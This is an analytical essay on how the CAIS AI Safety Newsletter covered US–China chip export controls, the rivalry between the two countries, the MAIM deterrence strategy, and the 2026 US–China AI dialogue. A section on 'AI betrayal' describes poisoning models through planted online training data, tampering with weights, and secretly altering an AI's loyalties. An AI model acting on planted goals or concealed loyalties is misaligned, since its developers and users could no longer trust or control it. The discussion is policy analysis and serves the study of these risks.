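While Congress was working to curb chip smuggling, the administration reopened legal sales to China. In April 2025 it had restricted exports of the H20, the weakened chip Nvidia then sold there. In July it let them resume, which CSET called "a significant reversal".

In issue #62, in late August, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reported that Nvidia had agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales. Six Democratic senators objected that the deal undermined national security, and CAIS noted that the Constitution and federal law both forbid export taxes, which the payment resembled. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the sales by saying that China would not get even America's "third-best" chips and that its developers would become "addicted" to American technology. Chinese regulators reportedly found his remarks insulting, and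 a week later urged companies to suspend their orders. In September China's internet regulator also told companies to cancel orders for another Nvidia chip, the RTX6000D, according to a Financial Times report cited by CSET (2025).

In December 2025 the administration went further and allowed sales of the H200, Nvidia's previous flagship, to approved Chinese customers for a 25 per cent fee. The Center for AI Safety wrote in issue #67 that the H200 had "roughly six times" the processing power of the H20. Nvidia's specifications put the ratio slightly higher:

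| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 96 | 4.0 |
| H100 | 989 | 80 | 3.35 |
| H200 | 989 | 141 | 4.8 |

The ratio is 6.7, the same as for the H100, so "nearly seven times" would have been closer. CAIS made a worse mistake when it wrote that the H20 had "deliberately hobbled" memory and bandwidth as well as processing power. The H20 has more and faster memory than the H100. The H200 therefore improves on the H20 most for training, which depends heavily on processing power. It adds less for answering questions, which the H20 already did well, because its memory bandwidth is only about 20 per cent higher.

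CAIS reported arguments for and against the sales. Lutnick argued that they keep China dependent on American technology and so hold back its own chip industry. The administration also hoped that American software would spread along with the hardware. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, argued that the H200 would let Chinese laboratories train frontier models at near-parity with American supercomputers. Critics at the Heritage Foundation expected China's chip industry to keep growing despite the sales, and the imported chips to strengthen Chinese AI directly.

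Lutnick's argument works only if Chinese companies buy American chips in place of Chinese ones. When chips are scarce, the companies will want both, and the American chips then add to China's total. Beijing's efforts to discourage purchases suggest that it took dependence seriously, but also show that it could refuse to become dependent. CAIS set out the arguments without judging them. It also didn't ask whether the 25 per cent fee was an unlawful export tax, although it had raised that problem about the smaller payment in August.

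Fudan University, citing a May 2026 Reuters report, said that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. That would allow sales of up to about 750,000 chips, more than five times CNAS's median estimate of the number smuggled in 2024. Actual deliveries may be lower, but at that scale licensing decisions could affect China's supply more than smuggling does.

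### The remote-access rule

Location verification does not stop a company in Beijing from remotely using a chip in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS announced the rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) and said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it.

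According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country, or whose parent company is based in one. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the final user is a qualifying American company. Malaysia and Thailand were the two countries CAIS had named in issue #55, eighteen months earlier.

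The policy partly conflicts with a suggestion CAIS had made in issue #62. Citing a RAND commentary, CAIS wrote that renting chips to China through the cloud might be better than selling them, because the chips stay in American custody and the owner can cut off access. The new rule doesn't forbid rental, and it is aimed at data centres in third countries, where American control is weaker. Still, by late 2026 the government was licensing sales of H200s while tightening control over rented compute, the reverse of what the argument in issue #62 would support.

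By then, chip controls had dropped out of the newsletter's headlines. None of the twelve issues the Center for AI Safety published from June to November 2026 (#75 to #86) has export controls or smuggling in its title or subtitle. Issue #82 led with a new US–China dialogue on AI. Issue #86 came out on 24 November, five days after the remote-access rule took effect, and its subtitle mentions Jensen Huang's return as Nvidia's chief executive.

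### The defence bill

Congress was meanwhile close to writing chip controls into law through the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported. In November the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills under consideration for the same package.

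Pressure grew after Huang resigned that month over a personal relationship that had raised national security concerns. He was back in the job when he appeared before House and Senate committees in early December, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The sponsors had needed only his approval to attach three chip bills to the defense bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress had yet to pass the package. The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The administration was still allowing sales of the H200, which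 is a generation older, case by case.

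## How the newsletter presented rivalry between the US and China

In September 2023, Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher who read the newsletter, published a complaint he had sent to CAIS about how issue #19 described the rivalry between the US and China. CAIS changed the text and told him how it intended to cover competition between the two countries.

### The complaint about issue #19

Sourbut objected to the chip story's introduction, which said that "China" smuggled chips, bought chips and invested in making them, as though one actor did all three. He argued that when a country is the subject of a sentence, readers take it to mean the government or the military, and that the sentence was false on that reading. Nvidia, an American company, was working around American rules to supply Chinese customers. He thought the rest of the story was much better because it named the companies involved.

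He argues that because chips are scarce, a chip that one company buys is unavailable to every other company, whatever its nationality. But a shortage hurts a company most when its direct competitors don't share it, and direct competitors tend to sell in the same market. Google therefore cares more about Microsoft's supply of chips than about Alibaba's.

He also wrote that us-against-them wording makes people think less clearly and closes off outcomes in which both sides gain. He thought governments were about as likely to calm an AI race as to worsen it, so careless wording could push them toward worsening it.

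CAIS accepted the point and rewrote the introduction.

| Subject | First version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | "The US and China have been competing for access to these chips for years" | Deleted |
| China's chip supply | "China has made several efforts to preserve their chip access", by smuggling, buying chips just under the limit and investing in its own industry | Nvidia "designed a new chip" that it could legally sell in China, and "Other chips have been smuggled into China" |
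| American industry | "the United States has struggled to build American chip manufacturing capacity" | "the U.S. government has struggled to support domestic chip manufacturing plants" |

The new version is more accurate about Nvidia, but it doesn't name any smugglers. It also no longer mentions Chinese investment in chipmaking, the only item on the list where "China" was a fair subject, since the Chinese government finances the industry. The Center for AI Safety kept the story's headline, "US-China Competition on AI Chips". The copy on the discussion forum LessWrong, *AISN #19*, still has the old wording.

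In its reply, CAIS said that zero-sum thinking about AI can encourage racing, excuse cutting corners on safety and hinder international cooperation. It said it would keep reporting on policies that governments adopt to compete, but wrote that "we avoid recommending 'race with China'".

Some commenters thought Sourbut had played down the role of governments too much. One pointed out that the American military and space programmes were important early customers for semiconductors, and that TSMC exists because Taiwan's government invited Morris Chang to start a chip company and paid half the start-up costs. Another said that even companies that aren't nationalised benefit their home countries through taxes, jobs and technology that a government could deny to an enemy in wartime. A third expected advanced AI to let one country overpower the rest, and thought each great power therefore had to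 assume the others would try.

Sourbut agreed that governments had influence, but said they mostly used blunt economic measures instead of directing the work as they had in the space race. He wanted writers who treat countries as the competitors to explain what they fear. If they fear that the US or Chinese government will take over the AI companies on its territory, much depends on how quickly and completely it could do so, and whether it would want to.

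Later evidence supports him on competition between companies. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, observed that Silicon Valley leaders often give China as the reason they have to race, although the strongest pressure seems to come from one another. For example, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reported in *AISN #73*, from May 2026, that Elon Musk, testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI, conceded that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. American developers had caught Chinese companies attempting this before, but CAIS thought Musk's might be the first admission that American companies also do it to each other.

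His description of governments has held up less well. In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety titled issue #75 "Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it", and restricting a particular company's model goes beyond adjusting the economy.

### Arms-control talks and international institutions

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had shown interest in cooperation before Sourbut complained. In July 2023, it reported in issue #15 that regulators in both countries had acted on generative AI in the same week, and hoped this was a sign that they could "eventually coordinate". This was weak evidence, because the Chinese rules made providers criminally liable for illegal content, such as incitement to subversion, and a government can want such rules without worrying about AI catastrophes.

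Issue #24, published a month after the exchange with Sourbut, gave much more space to cooperation. It led with an article by Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and Graham Allison, a Harvard professor, who wanted AI arms control between the United States and China. They proposed that Presidents Biden and Xi meet privately to discuss the risks of AI, what each government was doing about them and where the two could work together. A group of American and Chinese AI scientists would then continue the discussion. They also supported an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors civilian nuclear programmes for signs of weapons work.

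Kissinger and Allison based their case on the Cold War. Washington and Moscow were enemies, but each saw that terrorists or rogue actors with nuclear technology could threaten it from inside its own borders. This shared danger helped make several arms agreements possible. The argument requires only that the American and Chinese governments fear some of the same third parties, even if they distrust each other and keep competing. It is weaker as a reason for either government to limit its own most advanced AI, because a government may consider its own projects safe.

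The same issue summarised a report by the Legal Priorities Project, a research organisation, which sorted proposals for international AI institutions into seven models.

| Purpose | Existing example | What CAIS noted |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Scientists understood climate change well before the panel existed, unlike AI |
| Political consensus and norms | UN climate convention | Wide membership is hard to combine with close agreement |
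| Coordinated regulation | World Trade Organization | Members might have to follow common rules on developing and deploying AI |
| Enforcement | IAEA | AI may not be enough like nuclear energy |
| Emergency response | UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction | For AI, it would probably have to concentrate on prevention |
| Joint research | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Proposals often give it the job of speeding up safety research |
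| Shared benefits | IAEA nuclear fuel bank | Fair access could spread a dangerous technology |

The doubt about enforcement applies to Kissinger and Allison's proposal, though CAIS didn't connect the two. Nuclear inspectors can look for enriched uranium, which is hard to make and has few uses. AI inspectors would have no equally clear target, since the same chips can train a dangerous model or a harmless one. Chips can at least be counted, and a register like the one CAIS had suggested to combat smuggling might also help inspectors. But in October 2023 the United States was restricting chip exports to hold China back, which would make it harder for the two governments to agree to count chips together.

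CAIS also treated Chinese regulation as something to learn from. A Chinese standards body had drafted numerical tests for generative AI. Developers would have to sample their training data and find at least 96 per cent of the sample acceptable. A finished model should refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions that would break the law and answer at least 95 per cent of the rest. CAIS called this "technically rigorous governance" and contrasted it with the vaguer American AI Bill of Rights. It acknowledged that the legal obligations included censorship and "socialist values". This coverage met both standards CAIS had set itself in September, because it named the body responsible and did not urge anyone to race.

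Issue #47, in February 2025, is harder to reconcile with the reply to Sourbut. In it, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) endorsed a competitive aim by defending export controls partly for the advantage they give American companies. CAIS didn't tell those companies to go faster, so it kept to the letter of its policy, but it didn't mention how an American lead might affect cooperation. It also wrote that "China" had very capable models, when the model in question was DeepSeek's.

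### Superintelligence Strategy

Four weeks later, on 6 March 2025, the Center for AI Safety presented a fuller view of rivalry in *AI Safety Newsletter #49*. The issue summarised *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain and consider its development a matter of national security. Their strategy combines deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness.

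Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state that builds superintelligence could use it against its rivals, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals have reason to fear both outcomes, so they are likely to carry out or threaten sabotage, such as cyberattacks. The threat alone may be enough to stop a state from trying. Hendrycks and his coauthors call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't strike first because they expect retaliation.

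The comparison is limited because nuclear retaliation comes after an attack, which is hard to miss, while sabotage has to come before a project succeeds. A rival therefore needs to know that the project exists and roughly how far along it is. This is presumably why the strategy calls for transparency about AI infrastructure. It also calls for clear escalation protocols, so that each side knows what will provoke a response, and for data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one is less likely to start a wider war.

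MAIM relies on rivalry for safety, because each state holds back out of fear of the others. The part on nonproliferation covers the danger that terrorists and other non-state groups might use AI to make bioweapons or launch cyberattacks, which rival states could have a common interest in preventing. The proposals are for governments to track advanced chips and prevent smuggling, for developers to guard model weights like classified intelligence, and for technical safeguards against misuse.

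CAIS thus gave a reason for tracking chips that its earlier coverage lacked, but the reason fits the actual controls poorly. The controls target China, whereas a terrorist group would need only a few chips to run an open-weight model. Guarding weights doesn't help either once a developer has published them.

The paper's discussion of competitiveness treats rivalry as a contest that states should try to do well in. It recommends that they adopt AI in their militaries, make chips at home in case Taiwan is invaded, write clear laws for AI agents and soften the economic disruption from automation. CAIS ended its summary by saying that governments could in this way reduce existential threats "while ensuring they are not outpaced in AI development".

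The recommendations conflict with each other. A state that puts AI into its weapons and expands its chip industry may mean only to keep up, but a rival could see this as preparation for the bid for dominance that MAIM is supposed to deter. Export controls add to the problem because a country that is falling behind has the most to fear from its rival's success, and so the strongest motive for sabotage. The lead CAIS welcomed in issue #47 could therefore make the arrangement in issue #49 less stable.

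A reader's comment under the issue relayed the writer Robert Wright's objection that, if the argument for sabotage is correct, a rational adversary of the United States should have started attacking American AI projects in 2024, because waiting only lets the projects advance. No such campaign was apparent. The commenter wondered whether adversaries expected to gain more from stealing American technology than from destroying it.

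Foreign governments may also have doubted that superintelligence was close, or they may have feared retaliation more than they feared American AI. Sabotage could also have happened in secret. Most of these explanations would count against MAIM. A government that doubts superintelligence is coming won't threaten war to prevent it, and one that prefers to steal a model wants the project to succeed. Secret sabotage may delay a project, but it can't deter people who don't know about it.

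Sourbut's complaint also matters for the strategy. CAIS wrote about "states" building superintelligence, but the leading developers were companies, so MAIM can work only if a threatened government can make its companies stop. The US government's restriction of Fable in 2026 suggests that it has some of this power, though restricting a released model is easier than halting research inside a company.

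CAIS disclosed that Hendrycks, whose work it was describing, was its director, but it included no criticism of the paper. Its position on racing stayed consistent with its reply to Sourbut in one important respect, because the paper's strategy is meant to deter a race to superintelligence. However, the strategy also calls for states to compete in almost everything short of that.

### AI betrayal as a brake on racing

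The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) returned to deterrence in June 2026, when *AISN #74* described its new paper on AI betrayal, in which an AI system turns against the people who built or use it. An adversary might cause this by secretly changing the system's goals or loyalties, or by openly taking it over. A system might also become misaligned by accident, but the paper concentrates on deliberate betrayal.

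One cheap method is to post text, images or code online with subtle patterns that influence any model trained on them. Developers need a large share of the internet as training data and can't reliably filter out every poisoned sample. A more sophisticated attacker could break into a developer's systems and alter a model's weights directly.

The paper argues that fear of betrayal should make people cautious. A general who suspects that an enemy has tampered with autonomous weapons may decide not to deploy them. A developer may hesitate to automate its research with AI, because a disloyal system could pass its disloyalty on to a more capable successor. Since automated research could greatly speed up AI development, this hesitation would slow the race. CAIS called the effect "deterrence by betrayal" and presented it as a complement to *Superintelligence Strategy*.

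One advantage it has over MAIM is that nobody has to watch a rival's data centres, because each developer only has to doubt its own systems. It also doesn't treat countries as the only actors. CAIS's examples included a developer that builds secret instructions into AI it supplies to its own government, and a software engineer who retaliates after losing a job to AI.

But the developers most likely to race are probably those who worry least about betrayal, and a company that fears losing to a competitor may accept the risk, so the people deterred may be those who were already careful. Successful tampering is also hidden by design, so developers might not learn to fear it until a system had done serious damage.

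Governments that expect rivals to corrupt their AI may also blame a rival when a system fails by accident. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University had warned in May 2026 that one country could misread another's malfunctioning AI as a deliberate attack. CAIS didn't discuss this risk in issue #74.

### The Beijing summit and the talks of 2026

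AI was on the agenda when President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. He said afterwards that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails", the Center for AI Safety reported in issue #73. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

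Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the discussions would cover best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. This is close to the common interest that Kissinger and Allison identified in 2023. Bessent added that the talks were possible only because the United States was "in the lead", and that he doubted they would be happening if China were equally far ahead. CAIS reported the remark without comment. Its heading attributed the view to "U.S. officials", though it quoted only Bessent.

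Recent history gives little support to Bessent's view, which would mean that policies preserving the American lead, including chip controls, also help diplomacy. The two governments held talks on AI in May 2024 and agreed later that year that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. They then had no formal discussion of AI risks for two years, as *China-US launch AI dialogue* recounts. American companies had the strongest models for most or all of that time, so a lead was not enough to produce talks.

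New AI capabilities are a more likely cause of the change. CAIS cited a New York Times report that the administration had abandoned its hands-off approach to AI because Anthropic's Mythos model could speed up complex cyberattacks. Chinese experts had also been asking for talks before the summit. In February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, called for cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. This evidence doesn't rule out Bessent's claim that a Chinese lead would have prevented talks, but nobody can test that claim.

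In issue #73 CAIS also covered an event at which Senator Bernie Sanders brought American and Chinese researchers together to call for coordination on safety. But it left out the earlier talks and the debate among Chinese experts, which would have given readers a counterpoint to Bessent. Xiao argued, much as Sourbut had, that the "AI race" narrative increases mistrust and rewards the wrong behaviour. She considered a sweeping agreement unrealistic and preferred narrow projects, such as exchanges on safety testing and ways to communicate about incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argued that each country seeks security through a technological advantage, but both may end up less secure. She wanted shared guardrails, but said China would not accept rules that the United States had defined alone.

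Semafor found that Americans also disagreed about the talks, though not along party lines. Some saw value in a channel but were wary of trusting China, while others thought a dialogue could backfire.

Xi visited Washington in late September, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) led *AISN #82* with the news, under the title "The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI". "Resume" would have been more accurate than "Begin", since the two countries had already held talks in 2024. Among issues #75 to #86, it is the only one with China in its title or subtitle. Most of the others name AI companies, which is closer to how Sourbut had recommended describing the competition, although titles are only a rough guide to what an issue covers.

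The governments described the agreement in different words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council on an "AI Dialogue". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said the leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The State Council evidently did not use the new term. The term could mislead readers of issue #49, because President Trump uses it for AI in general, not for systems that surpass humans in nearly every domain.

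Berkowitz (2026) reported for Axios, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. The incident channel may matter more than the dialogue in an emergency. It resembles one of the mechanisms Xiao had proposed, and could support the escalation protocols that MAIM requires. If an AI system in one country damaged something in the other, officials could use the channel to explain that it was an accident. This would work only if they were willing to admit that they had lost control of the system and the other side believed them.
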